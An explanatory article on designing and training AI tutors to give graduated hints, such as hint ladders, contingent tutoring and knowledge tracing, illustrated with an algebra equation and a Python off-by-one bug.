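# Training AI assistants to give graduated help instead of refusals or full answers

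## What graduated help is, and why assistants tend to give the answer instead

Graduated help is tutoring in stages, each revealing more than the last but no more than the student needs. Good human tutors do this by habit, and teaching software has been designed to do it for decades. The AI assistants that students now consult about homework run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever they receive. By default, these assistants mostly give the answer.

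Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 + x. The student multiplies only the x by 3, writes 3x − 2 = 12 + x, and gets x = 7. Putting 7 back into the original equation gives 15 on the left and 19 on the right. The student cannot find the mistake and asks an assistant for help.

The assistant might refuse because this is homework. A refusal leaves the exercise for the student to solve but teaches them nothing. Their solution is one bracket away from correct, and they still have no better idea where to look.

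A full solution takes three lines: 3x − 6 = 12 + x, then 2x = 18, then x = 9. It gives the student something to hand in and a correct example, which is valuable if they study it closely. But a student who only copies it gets no practice. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues in which AI help without safeguards improved students' performance during practice but lowered their later performance without help.

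Staged help would start with a general prompt, such as "Look at your first line again. What does the 3 multiply?" Many students will then see the slip, write 3x − 6 and finish alone. If a student is still lost, the tutor adds a hint that the 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket. If that fails too, the tutor expands the bracket, explains why the −2 became −6, and leaves the student to solve the rest of the equation.

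### Hints, scaffolding and fading

A hint narrows down where to look or which rule applies, and leaves the step itself to the student. A worked step is one step of a solution that the tutor carries out in full, usually with the reason. Tutoring software commonly arranges its hints in a fixed order. LearnLab, a learning-science research centre in Pittsburgh, describes one such design in *Hint sequence*. The student can click "Explain more" to get the next hint, which is usually more specific, or "OK" to go back to the problem. The last hint, called the bottom-out hint, states the next step or the answer outright. For the student above, it might read "Write 3x − 6 on the left-hand side."

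Even that leaves the student to collect terms and divide. A leak, by contrast, is a tutor reply that gives away the solution or leaves only trivial work. "You get 2x = 18, so what is x?" is a leak, even though it is phrased as a question and doesn't include the answer, 9. To tell these kinds of reply apart, a designer needs a written list of help levels, from least to most revealing. That list is a help ladder, and each level is a rung.

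Scaffolding is an older and broader idea. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the metaphor in 1976 to describe how adults help young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The adult handles the parts the child can't do, and the child does the rest. So a tutor who does the arithmetic while a student learns to expand brackets is scaffolding, even if the tutor gives no hints.

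Teachers have to withdraw scaffolding as the student becomes able to work alone, a process called fading. LearnLab's *Fading* describes a teacher gradually blanking out the steps of a worked example until the student is solving an ordinary problem. So help increases within an exercise if the student stays stuck, but should decrease from one exercise to the next.

### The assistance dilemma

Every tutor has to decide how much to tell a student. VanLehn (2007) describes this as a choice between telling and eliciting. When a student asks why the heart goes "lub, dub", the tutor can explain the four chambers in a monologue or draw the explanation out with a series of questions. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the general problem of when instruction should provide help and when it should withhold it the "assistance dilemma". They introduced the term in a 2007 review of experiments with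 Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that check each step of a student's work and offer hints on request.

One argument for giving students information is that they cannot work out everything themselves. Someone who has never seen the rule for multiplying out a bracket will not find it by looking longer at the first line. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* lists floundering, frustration and lost time as drawbacks of too little help. Giving information is also accurate and quick, and it lets the student work on the part of the problem that is new.

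The case for withholding help, as *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) summarises it, is that students who get less help have to generate a solution and draw on prior knowledge, and that what they produce themselves matters more for learning than what they hear. LearnLab notes that generous help can lower engagement and keep lasting memories from forming. It can also hide a gap in understanding, since a student who reads the answer 3x − 6 and nods may still expand 5(y − 1) as 5y − 1 the next day.

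Koedinger and Aleven wanted researchers to break "help" into separate dimensions and find, for each, the amount that suits the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows. Experiments on when to help have since answered part of this question. Their view rules out both always giving the answer and always responding with another question, because each policy ignores the lesson's goal and the student's knowledge.

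### How developers train an assistant

An assistant's habits come from its training, which usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, processes a very large body of text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word or fragment slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including one that begins with an equation.

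Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples, in which people or other models have written the reply an assistant should give. The model learns to imitate these replies, whether they ask about the bracket as a tutor would or give a finished solution.

Choosing between two replies is much faster than writing an ideal one, so developers also collect preferences. A rater sees one prompt with two replies and marks the better one. Each judgment yields a preference, which *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) defines as a prompt with its winning and losing replies. Preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs to make the winning reply more likely and the losing reply less likely. The other common method is to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score. In the usual version, if two replies have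 scores $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead gives the first reply a chance of about 88%.

Those scores are then used for reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply gets a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of reply that get higher rewards more frequent. When the reward comes from a model that predicts human raters' choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward can also come from a program that checks an answer, or from a test the student takes after the lesson. The developer has to choose a reward but doesn't have to show the model examples of good replies. The model gradually shifts towards whatever kinds of reply are rewarded, whether or not the developer intended them.

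### Why single-reply ratings favour the answer

Assistants have a strong tendency to give the answer by default. In a test of Socratic tutoring, *Beyond Direct Answering* found that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with no training for the task had a leak rate of 96.7%.

The figure in *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) reflects default behavior rather than a limit on what models can do, since a system with tutoring instructions in its prompt did not fail in the same way. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models on simulated users in six domains, including mathematics tutoring, and found that models that performed well on the task did not necessarily meet the needs users had expressed.

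Assistants tend to give the answer partly because solving and teaching are different goals. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) observes in its survey of the field that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) argues that tuning for direct question-answering undermines teaching, which depends on holding answers back. Macina and colleagues trace the habit to pretraining text, which is full of questions followed directly by answers, and to later ratings of single replies, which reward immediate helpfulness.

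The ratings deserve a closer look because a developer can change them. Raters normally judge only the reply to the last message in a conversation, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes the judgments as rapid, local comparisons, largely cut off from what the user does afterwards. Such a rater might compare two replies to the algebra student. One has three correct lines ending in x = 9, and the other asks what the 3 multiplies. The first is complete, and the rater can check it in seconds. The question is useful only if the student answers it, spots the slip, finishes the problem and later expands another bracket unaided, but the rater records a verdict before any of this can happen. The rater can presumably do algebra already and so learns nothing from the question. A reward model trained on enough of these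 verdicts scores questions low.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the same bias also makes models tend to guess what an ambiguous question means instead of asking. They had a simulated user answer the model's clarifying question, then based the label on whether the model's next reply gave the answer that user wanted. Across three base models, training on these labels gave scores 4–5% higher than training on ordinary ones. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored each reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. On a document-editing task, this produced better documents, with less text to read, than rewarding the immediate reply did.

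Both results support the diagnosis, though neither experiment involved teaching. The users wanted an answer or a document, and a good question helped them get it within a few turns. The benefit of a tutor's question may not appear until next week's test, which is outside the conversation.

Rewarding a tutor for the student's next success instead of the rater's approval would still reward it for revealing answers. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, examined 10,235 code submissions from a programming course at Berkeley, where two versions of an AI tutor commented on failed attempts. Of the advice that students acted on, they applied 67.8% correctly in their next submission when the first version's feedback revealed the answer and 50.9% when it did not. For the second version, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to copying.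 The second version rarely revealed answers, so its 79.4% is based on about two dozen messages at most, but the difference is in the same direction for both versions.

Student demand does not seem to explain why assistants tend to give the answer. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students and found that 65.6% chose hints that would let them continue thinking, while 3.0% wanted the correct answer directly. These are questionnaire responses, and a student with ten minutes to a deadline may choose differently, but they give developers little reason to assume that students want instant answers from a tutor.

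The practice has continued despite the criticism. In November 2026, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* described mainstream training methods as relying heavily on real-time judgments of individual replies. It also criticized Constitutional AI, a method that trains models on written principles, for generally focusing on isolated outputs.

### The order of the work

Using language models in place of human judges and students makes it practical to build a tutor that gives graduated help. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. It can score every reply in a training run, but its scores only partly agree with people's. When Niousha and colleagues measured teaching quality, their judge matched two human annotators less closely than the annotators matched each other. A simulated student is a language model that plays the learner. It can be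 instructed to act confused, or it can be a small model that makes real mistakes, as in the work of Macina and colleagues. Adak and colleagues warn that if a simulator is easy to exploit, the tutor will be rewarded for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

The designer first defines the levels of help precisely enough that two people would assign the same reply to the same level. The designer then sets rules for what a student must try, or fail at, before the tutor reveals more. After that, the designer decides whom the rules apply to, because a pupil and an accountant may type the same equation, and the accountant only needs the answer.

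A developer needs tests before training begins, because without them it's impossible to tell whether a tutor has learned to hold back answers or has just become unhelpful. The tests have to catch both leaked answers and needless refusals. The developer then trains the model on example dialogues, on ranked replies, or with a reward signal. Even a well-trained model will sometimes give in when a student pleads for the answer, so the developer also needs a way to enforce the limits while the tutor is running.

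The last step is to try the tutor with students and see what they can do without it. Researchers often skip this step. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality and 10 measured whether people had learned anything.

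## Writing the levels of help, from a general prompt to a worked step

"Start with small hints" is too vague to define a level of help, because it doesn't specify how much a small hint can reveal. Psychologists, special-education teachers and developers of tutoring software have been writing more precise sequences of help since the 1970s, and a designer can reuse most of an existing one.

### Ladders already in use

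In the 1976 pyramid study by Wood, Bruner and Ross, the tutor let each child try, gave spoken help when the child got stuck, and stepped in further only if that failed. Wood and David Middleton's companion study of 1975 found that the most successful mothers adjusted how far they stepped in to suit the child. Wood and Wood (1999) describe the pattern behind this work in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*. A learner in trouble gets a cue at once. If it doesn't help, the next cue is more explicit, and after about three cues the tutor gives the answer or demonstrates the next step. Wood and Wood built the same pattern into QUADRATIC, an algebra program for 14- and 15-year-olds, with five levels of help that run from general feedback on the learner's last action to a demonstration of the next one.

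The pattern is well known but has not been tested much. A 1978 experiment compared it with three less responsive ways of teaching, with eight children in each group. Hendrick reports in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that 45 years later nobody had published a direct replication.

Special-education teachers use a stricter version, the system of least prompts. In *Steps for Implementation*, Neitzel and Wolery (2009) explain how to write its levels for autistic learners. The bottom level is always no help, so that the learner can try alone. The top level is a controlling prompt, which reliably produces the right response. The system needs at least three levels and in practice no more than five, partly because each extra level makes a struggling learner wait longer for help that works. In their example of teaching a child to ask for more juice, the teacher first waits beside the empty cup,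 then holds up the pitcher with an inquiring look, then asks a question, and finally says the words for the child to copy. The evidence here is thin too. In 2018, the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, could not draw any conclusion about how well the system works for students with intellectual disabilities.

AutoTutor, a program from the University of Memphis that teaches physics and computer literacy through conversation, uses four moves. A pump is a request for more ("What else?"), a hint points towards an idea the student has left out, a prompt is a question with one missing word to fill in, and an assertion states the idea outright. For the student who turned 3(x − 2) into 3x − 2, the pump might be "Go on", the hint "What about the second term in the bracket?", the prompt "The 3 multiplies the x and also the…?" and the assertion "The 3 multiplies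 the −2 as well."

*Learning with an algebra computer tutor* (Sale and Muldner) reproduces hint sequences from two well-established tutors. In Andes, which teaches university physics, a student who has used cosine instead of sine first sees "Check your trigonometry". The next hint gives the general formula for the component of a vector along an axis. The last, or bottom-out, hint is to replace cos(20°) with sin(20°). The Geometry Cognitive Tutor takes four steps to help a student find a radius. It asks for the radius of circle A, then asks how to calculate that from the diameter, then states that a radius is half the diameter, and finally gives the value, 46.5.

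### Eight rungs, worked on two exercises

The most detailed recent set of help levels is for programming. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university data structures courses, with eight levels from H0 to H7. The first five allow no code. The last gives the full solution and is available only if an instructor has turned it on.

The table below applies Pisan's rungs to the equation and to this short Python loop, which should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

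```
total = 0
for i in range(1, n):
    total = total + i
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops just before n, so the loop leaves out the last number, which is called an off-by-one bug. When n is 5, the total is 10 instead of 15. In the equation column, a solution with blanks replaces pseudocode, a program outline in near-ordinary language.

| Rung | What the tutor may do | Equation: the student wrote 3x − 2 = 12 + x | Loop: the student gets 10 instead of 15 |
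|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "Thanks for writing out each line." | "It runs, so you have something to work with." |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "You want the value of x that makes the two sides equal." | "The total should cover every whole number from 1 to n, including n." |
| H2 | Point to the relevant concept | "Look up the rule for multiplying out a bracket." | "Look up how `range` treats its second number." |
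| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | "What does the 3 multiply?" | "When n is 5, what is the last value of i?" |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words | "Multiply out the bracket, gather the x terms on one side and the numbers on the other, then divide." | "Pick a small n, write down each value of i, and compare your list with the numbers you meant to add." |
| H5 | Work through a different problem | "4(y − 1) = 5 + y becomes 4y − 4 = 5 + y, then 3y = 9, then y = 3." | "To print the months 1 to 12, write `for m in range(1, 13): print(m)`. The range stops before 13." |
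| H6 | Give an outline with the key parts blank | "3x − __ = 12 + x, then __x = __, then x = __." | "Set total to 0. For each i from 1 up to and including __, add i to total." |
| H7 | Give the full solution | "3x − 6 = 12 + x, then 2x = 18, then x = 9." | The original code with `range(1, n + 1)` |

The same level of help can give away much more on one exercise than on another. Restating the equation at H1 doesn't help a student who knows what solving means but mishandles brackets. But restating the loop exercise shows the words "including n" to a student whose only mistake was leaving n out, and many such students would need no further help.

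A higher level can also help less than the one below it. At H6 the student sees "3x − __". A student who still believes the 3 multiplies only the x will write 2 in the blank and repeat the mistake. The worked example at H5 at least shows them the rule in use.

H0 is the only level with no subject matter. Encouragement can accompany help at any level, and Wood, Bruner and Ross listed both controlling a child's frustration and demonstrating the task among a tutor's jobs. A stuck student shouldn't have to wait through a turn of pure encouragement before getting a hint.

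Pisan's ladder has no rung for a single worked step. A tutor that expands the bracket to 3x − 6 and leaves the rest to the student reveals more than a template with blanks but much less than the full solution. This gap hardly matters for the loop, because the one corrected line is the whole solution. But in a ten-step physics problem, showing one step gives far less help than showing all ten, so a designer should add a rung for it between H6 and H7.

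### What new information does this rung reveal?

To check whether two adjacent levels of help are distinct, the writer can list what a student who understood everything up to the lower level would learn from the next one. If the list is empty, the writer should merge the two levels. If it has several items that a student could use separately, there is room for another level.

*RECALL prompting hierarchy improves responsiveness for autistic children* describes the clearest example, a reading programme for young children with autism or language delay. An adult asks a question about a story, such as what the dog did in the yard. If the child can't answer, the adult lays out three pictures. After a wrong answer or ten seconds of silence, the adult removes a wrong picture and asks again. After another failure, the adult removes the remaining wrong picture and gives the answer. Each removal leaves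 one fewer wrong option, so a child guessing at random goes from a one in three chance of being right to one in two, and then to certainty.

In algebra, a designer can list facts instead of counting pictures. The Geometry Cognitive Tutor's sequence passes the test because its hints add the goal, the known quantity to start from, the rule and the result, one at a time. The Andes sequence has a gap between the general formula and "replace cos(20°) with sin(20°)", where the student learns both which term is wrong and what to put there. A hint such as "Which function have you used for this component?" would separate the two.

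The most common mistake is to write levels that differ only in wording. "Check your first line", "Look again at how you started" and "Are you sure about line one?" all give the same hint, so if the first doesn't help a student, the others won't either. A teacher following SWSC's *Most-to-Least & Least-to-Most Prompting* gives a prompt once and, if it fails, moves up a level instead of repeating it.

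Designers risk this fault when they define levels by quantity. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to write hints at three levels, which help train other models, not students. The lowest level points to the key concept, the middle one provides "more direction" on the method or intermediate steps, and the highest gives "substantial guidance". The lowest level specifies what kind of information to give, but the other two mostly specify how much, so one writer's medium hint could easily be another's detailed one. The prompt also requires each level to build on the one before, which is a good rule to copy.

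Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024), in *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, wrote tighter definitions. Their system produces four hints for each request:

- An orientation hint names at most one unfinished subgoal and nothing else.
- An instrumental hint describes the first error and the right approach, without a specific solution.
- A worked-example hint shows similar code for a different situation.
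- A bottom-out hint gives up to five lines of the code the student needs next.

The prompts also limit both kinds of verbal hint to between 10 and 50 words. Experts judged that nearly all the hints matched their intended level, but that a quarter of the worked examples were not a suitable next step. Some covered two steps, such as importing a library and writing the loop. The four hints in a set also sometimes addressed different problems, so a more specific hint did not always help with the problem the earlier one raised. Each hint therefore needs to cover only one step, and all the hints in a set need to cover the same step.

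A designer can have the model write each exercise's hints in advance, so that a teacher can check them against the definitions, or during the conversation, to suit the student's progress. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) covers both strategies. Writing the hints in advance is safer when exercises are fixed and mistakes are predictable, as with the bracket.

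### Naming the mistake

A level of help that restricts the format of a reply but not its content can still give away too much, as happened with Pisan's tutor. On debugging questions, the model followed the ban on code but stated the exact bug in prose, for instance that the student had written less-than-or-equal where the loop needed less-than. Pisan counted this as over-help. Under the revised instructions for low levels, the model was to point to the area and ask one leading question, without naming the bug, the wrong symbol or the fix. An algebra hint with the same fault would be "You forgot to multiply the −2 by 3," which contains no equation but leaves the student only 3 × 2 to work out.

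Other designers see naming the mistake as fairly light help. The LISP tutor, an early programming tutor from Carnegie Mellon University, did it constantly. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a student who wants a loop to return a variable and types only its name. The tutor confirms that this is the right variable, explains that typing its name won't return it, and asks which operator will. After ten years of building such tutors, Anderson and colleagues concluded that immediate, short and directed error messages worked best.

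*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of GPT-4o feedback in an online web-development course. For each assignment, students randomly received one kind, or none beyond the usual error messages. Diagnostic feedback, the leanest kind, described up to three errors without explaining how to fix them. General feedback added explanations and next steps, and single-issue feedback did the same for one error only. Students reached a correct solution about 18% faster with diagnostic feedback than with no feedback, 19% faster with single-issue feedback and 11% faster with general feedback. Diagnostic feedback also reduced the number of attempts the most, by about 18%.

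These figures measure speed, not learning. The analysis included only assignments that students solved within 30 minutes, so it leaves out cases where a student given only a list of errors stayed stuck. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that adding repair instructions to the list helps students reach a solution sooner.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much the name of a mistake reveals about its fix. Naming an off-by-one bug almost tells the student how to fix it. In a long program, "you never update the counter" still leaves the student to work out where to update it and by how much. Naming the mistake should be its own level of help, above the leading question, but where the name gives away the fix, the designer should treat it as a bottom-out hint.

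### Starting general or starting specific

A general first hint lets students who need only a nudge do the rest themselves, and it helps the tutor identify them. But a novice may learn nothing from it. For example, "Check your trigonometry" helps a student who knows trigonometry and has made a mistake, but not one who doesn't know when to use sine.

Xiao and colleagues saw both outcomes when twelve beginners worked on three Python exercises while thinking aloud. The beginners could click for a more specific hint whenever they wanted. In 35 of 59 cases where experts had judged the hints appropriate, the students did not correct their code until they had read the worked example. In five more they needed the bottom-out hint. One student who had forgotten how to write a loop read the instrumental hint, agreed that this was where she was stuck, and went straight on to the code.

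Four of the twelve students were frustrated by general hints that repeated what they already knew. General hints also did more harm when they were wrong. All three misleading hints that led students to make a wrong change were verbal, whereas students spotted the errors in faulty code every time.

But general hints were often enough when the student had misunderstood the exercise. Four students had forgotten to count only the women in a data set, and a verbal reminder fixed the mistake. A student who knew the material but had misread or overlooked something could start with a general hint, while one who didn't know the syntax or the next step needed an example.

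This was a small study without a comparison group, and its worked examples gave away an unusual amount of the answer. In one exercise, students had to count ice-cream flavours. The worked example counted book genres, and its code was identical to the bottom-out hint, the last level of help, except for the names and a column number. The hint added almost no new information, so it isn't surprising that few students needed it. A worked example therefore needs a limit on how closely it may resemble the exercise. Sale and Muldner cite two experiments in which students learned more from examples that were less similar to the problem.

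In their own experiment, 50 university students solved 12 algebra problems with a tutor that offered either only general, high-level hints or only specific, bottom-out hints. Among the 47 students analyzed, both groups scored almost the same on a later test. Students who asked for more high-level hints tended to learn more, but the researchers found no such link for bottom-out hints.

But their high-level hints became quite specific. If a student asked twice, the tutor named the term to move and the operation to use, such as moving b to the other side using addition, which left the student only to write down the new equation. The experiment therefore compared telling students which step to take with telling them exactly what to type, and it provides little evidence about truly general prompts.

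General hints also become less useful as an exercise goes on. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), a review, cites work by Roest and colleagues in which a language model's hints had too little detail when students were near the end of a programming assignment. By then a student already has the plan and is usually missing a detail. A sensible default is to begin with a leading question (H3) when the student has shown work that contains a small mistake, and with an example (H5) when the student has never seen the rule or syntax. Restating the task is worthwhile only if the student seems to have misread it.

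### Whether to keep the last rung

The last hint may be worth keeping even though some students click straight through to it and copy it. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) argues that some of these students are looking for a worked example, and that the important thing is whether they think about it once they have it.

They tested this on logs from the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, which record when a student acts but not what the student is thinking. They estimated each student's thinking time from two pieces:

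$$\text{hint time} = (T_1 - E) + (T_2 - U)$$

Here $T_1$ is the time between seeing the bottom-out hint and entering the right answer, and $E$ is the time it takes to type the answer, about a second. $T_2$ is the time the student then spends on the next step, and $U$ is the time that student usually spends on a step that follows one solved without a bottom-out hint. The first bracket captures thinking before answering, and the second captures any extra reflection afterwards. Shih and colleagues used medians for $T_1$, $T_2$ and $U$ so that breaks from the work wouldn't count as thinking.

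Among 18 students using the ordinary tutor, hint time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain, compared with 0.23 for total time on task. Among 19 who also had to name the theorem behind each answer, the correlation for hint time was 0.41. The samples are tiny, and careful students may learn more from everything they read. The result counts against treating every request for a bottom-out hint as cheating, though it doesn't show that these hints cause learning.

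An experiment with Andes gives more direct support for showing complete solutions. In Ringenberg and VanLehn's *Scaffolding Problem Solving with Annotated, Worked-Out Examples to Promote Deep Learning* (2006), some students got graded hints when they asked for help and others got an annotated example. The study found the examples at least as effective. According to LearnLab's *Ringenberg Examples-as-Help*, the students who got examples solved fewer practice problems and spent less time on them.

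Some students will still be stuck after every hint. Neitzel and Wolery require the last prompt to produce a correct response, so that no attempt ends in failure. Xiao and colleagues warn that frustrated students may go to ChatGPT for the full answer. It makes sense to include a last level that gives the student a step, but to limit it to one step and write it as an example worth studying. "Replace cos(20°) with sin(20°)" gives the student something to copy. "The 3 multiplies both terms, so 3(x − 2) becomes 3x − 6. Now collect the x terms" also explains the step and leaves the student the next one to do.

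Every level of help below the full solution should leave the student some of what the exercise is meant to teach, so the designer needs to write down what that is and check each level against it. A hint that leaves only arithmetic fails this check unless arithmetic is the lesson. For example, "You get 2x = 18, so what is x?" gives away what an exercise on brackets is meant to teach, but it leaves the whole exercise to a younger class learning to divide both sides by the same number. In the loop exercise, revealing `n + 1` leaves the student none of the lesson. The last ordinary level there should be the example with the months, and the tutor should give the corrected line only after the student has made a real attempt to apply that example.

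## Deciding when to give more help and when to give less

Once a designer has written the levels of help, the tutor needs a rule for moving between them. The best-known rule, which Wood and Wood built into QUADRATIC, is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. They call this contingent tutoring because the level of help depends on what the pupil has just done. A pupil who succeeds after a level 3 hint gets a level 2 hint the next time they ask, while a pupil who asks again without succeeding gets a level 4 hint.

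The table applies this rule to 3(x − 2) = 12 + x, using Pisan's levels. The tutor starts at H3, the default for a small mistake.

| Turn | The student writes | Outcome | The tutor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x − 2 = 12 + x | First mistake | H3: "What does the 3 multiply?" |
| 2 | "The x", then the same line | Failure, so up one level | H4: "Multiply every term in the bracket by the number outside it." |
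| 3 | 3x − 5 = 12 + x | Failure, so up one level | H5: "4(y − 1) = 5 + y becomes 4y − 4 = 5 + y." |
| 4 | 3x − 6 = 12 + x | Success, so any further help drops to H4 | "Yes. Carry on." |
| 5 | 4x = 18 | Mistake on a new step | H4: "To clear the x from the right, do the same thing to both sides." |
| 6 | 2x = 18, x = 9 | Success, so any further help drops to H3 | "Correct. Now try 5(y − 1) = 3y + 7." |

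The rule is crude in two places here. On turn 3, the student understands that the 3 affects the second term but subtracts it instead of multiplying. This is progress, but the rule counts it as another failure. On turn 5, because the student had trouble with brackets earlier, the tutor gives a fairly explicit hint about collecting terms when a question might have been enough. Keeping a separate record for each skill would avoid the second problem.

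Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) directly replicated the 1978 experiment on this rule in *What it takes to tutor*. They randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to contingent teaching, demonstration, spoken instruction, or a mixture of demonstration and speech, then tested the children alone on the same kind of construction task. Children taught contingently did no better than the other groups. The tutors followed their instructions about as accurately as the original ones had (68.9% of the time against 70%), so poor execution doesn't explain the difference from 1978.

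The study involved three-year-olds playing with wooden blocks, which is very different from teenagers solving equations. Smit told Hendrick that many of the children lost attention, and that this might partly explain the result. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, she also said that the study does not show that scaffolding never works. The contingent rule is still a reasonable default for choosing the next level of help, but a developer can't assume that following it will make students learn more.

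The rule also leaves open how long to wait before helping. In *The Why?*, a 2002 keynote, Wood admitted that he had once thought this was simple and no longer did. Every commercial tutoring program he and Heather Wood had found offered help after a fixed time or number of attempts. The Woods couldn't justify any particular limit, so they let pupils using QUADRATIC decide when to ask for help.

### Estimating what the student knows

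Bayesian Knowledge Tracing keeps the separate record for each skill that the contingent rule lacks. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, describe how Cognitive Tutors use it. The program treats a skill, such as expanding a bracket, as either learned or not learned, and updates the probability that the student has learned it after each attempt. It needs four numbers for each skill:

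- $L$, the probability that the student already knows the skill
- $S$, the probability of a slip, meaning a mistake by a student who knows it
- $G$, the probability of a correct guess by a student who doesn't
- $T$, the probability of learning the skill at each opportunity to use it

The first step revises $L$ in light of the student's answer:

$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}$$

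$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{LS}{LS + (1-L)(1-G)}$$

The second step allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill. If $P$ is the result of the first step, then

$$L_{\text{new}} = P + (1-P)T$$

Suppose $L$ starts at 0.40, with $S = 0.10$, $G = 0.20$ and $T = 0.10$. If the student expands the bracket correctly, the first step gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the second raises this to 0.775. If the student gets it wrong, the first step gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the second raises this to about 0.17. After that mistake, three correct expansions on later exercises would raise the estimate to 0.53, then 0.85, then 0.97.

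Cognitive Tutors use these estimates to choose problems. A student keeps getting problems on a set of skills until the estimate for each skill reaches 0.95. The estimates don't affect the hints, which students still get on request.

A designer could also use the estimate to set a help ceiling, the highest level the tutor may use in a given turn. For instance, the tutor might go no further than a leading question (H3) when the estimate is above 0.80, a worked example of a different problem (H5) between 0.30 and 0.80, and a single worked step below 0.30. The student above would start with a ceiling of H5. The first mistake would make a worked step available, and the three later successes would bring the ceiling back to H5 and then down to H3, so the estimate would control the fading of help. These cut-offs are illustrative, and a developer would have to test them on students.

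The four numbers also need care. Developers of Cognitive Tutors fit them to the records of earlier students, which a new tutor doesn't have. University of Pennsylvania's *Knowledge Inference*, a set of lecture slides, works through the same example with a slip rate of 0.30. There, a wrong answer lowers the estimate only to 0.28, because the mistake is more likely to be carelessness. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed that if the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1, the estimate falls after correct answers and rises after wrong ones. He also derived the value that the estimate approaches when a student keeps failing:

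$$\frac{(1-G)T}{1-G-S}$$

With the numbers used here, that comes to 0.08/0.70, or about 0.11. A designer who reserved the most explicit help for students below 0.10 would never give it to this student, no matter how many mistakes the student made.

The standard method counts only the first attempt at each item. When a tutor gives hints, a student who copies 3x − 6 from a worked step has shown very little understanding. If the program counted the copied line as a success, the estimate would rise and the tutor would withdraw help from someone who still needed it. Even a student with an estimate of 0.90 may be completely stuck on an unusual problem, and a fixed ceiling of H3 would prevent the tutor from giving more help. It is therefore best to use the estimate to set the ceiling at the start of a step, and then use the contingent rule to raise the ceiling after each real but unsuccessful attempt.

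### Waiting to be asked

If students get help only when they ask for it, those who need it most may miss out, because they are often the worst at asking. In the QUADRATIC study of 42 pupils, Wood and Wood split the sample by prior knowledge. The weaker pupils made twice as many errors and corrected fewer of them alone, yet they asked for help after only 11% of their errors, compared with 27% for the stronger pupils. Help worked about equally well for both groups when they received it.

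Two of the weaker pupils show how hard it is for an observer to judge a request for help. Hazel asked for help continually, even on the simplest tasks, and made only one slip. She made one of the largest gains in the study, though a strict tutor might have cut her off. Max also asked fairly often, but he made many errors, including 13 in a row, and improved very little. Once the researchers had allowed for prior knowledge, the weaker pupils who tended to ask instead of risking an error did better afterwards. The stronger pupils showed no such pattern, and those who did well tended to wait longer before asking.

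Razzaq and Heffernan (2010), in *Hints*, found that students learned more on average when they could request hints than when hints came automatically. The study included 72 eighth-grade students using ASSISTments, a mathematics practice system. Each student worked on one topic with hints on request and on another with a hint after every error. The 61 who finished both gained an average of 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and 4.1 with automatic hints. The difference came from students who asked for many hints. Those who asked for few gained about the same with either method.

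The experiment lasted one class period, the students were used to asking for hints, and the tests before and after each topic had only four questions. The confidence interval for the effect ranges from almost zero to large. Even so, the experiment gives developers reason to doubt the policy of giving a hint after every mistake, since some mistakes are slips that the student would have caught.

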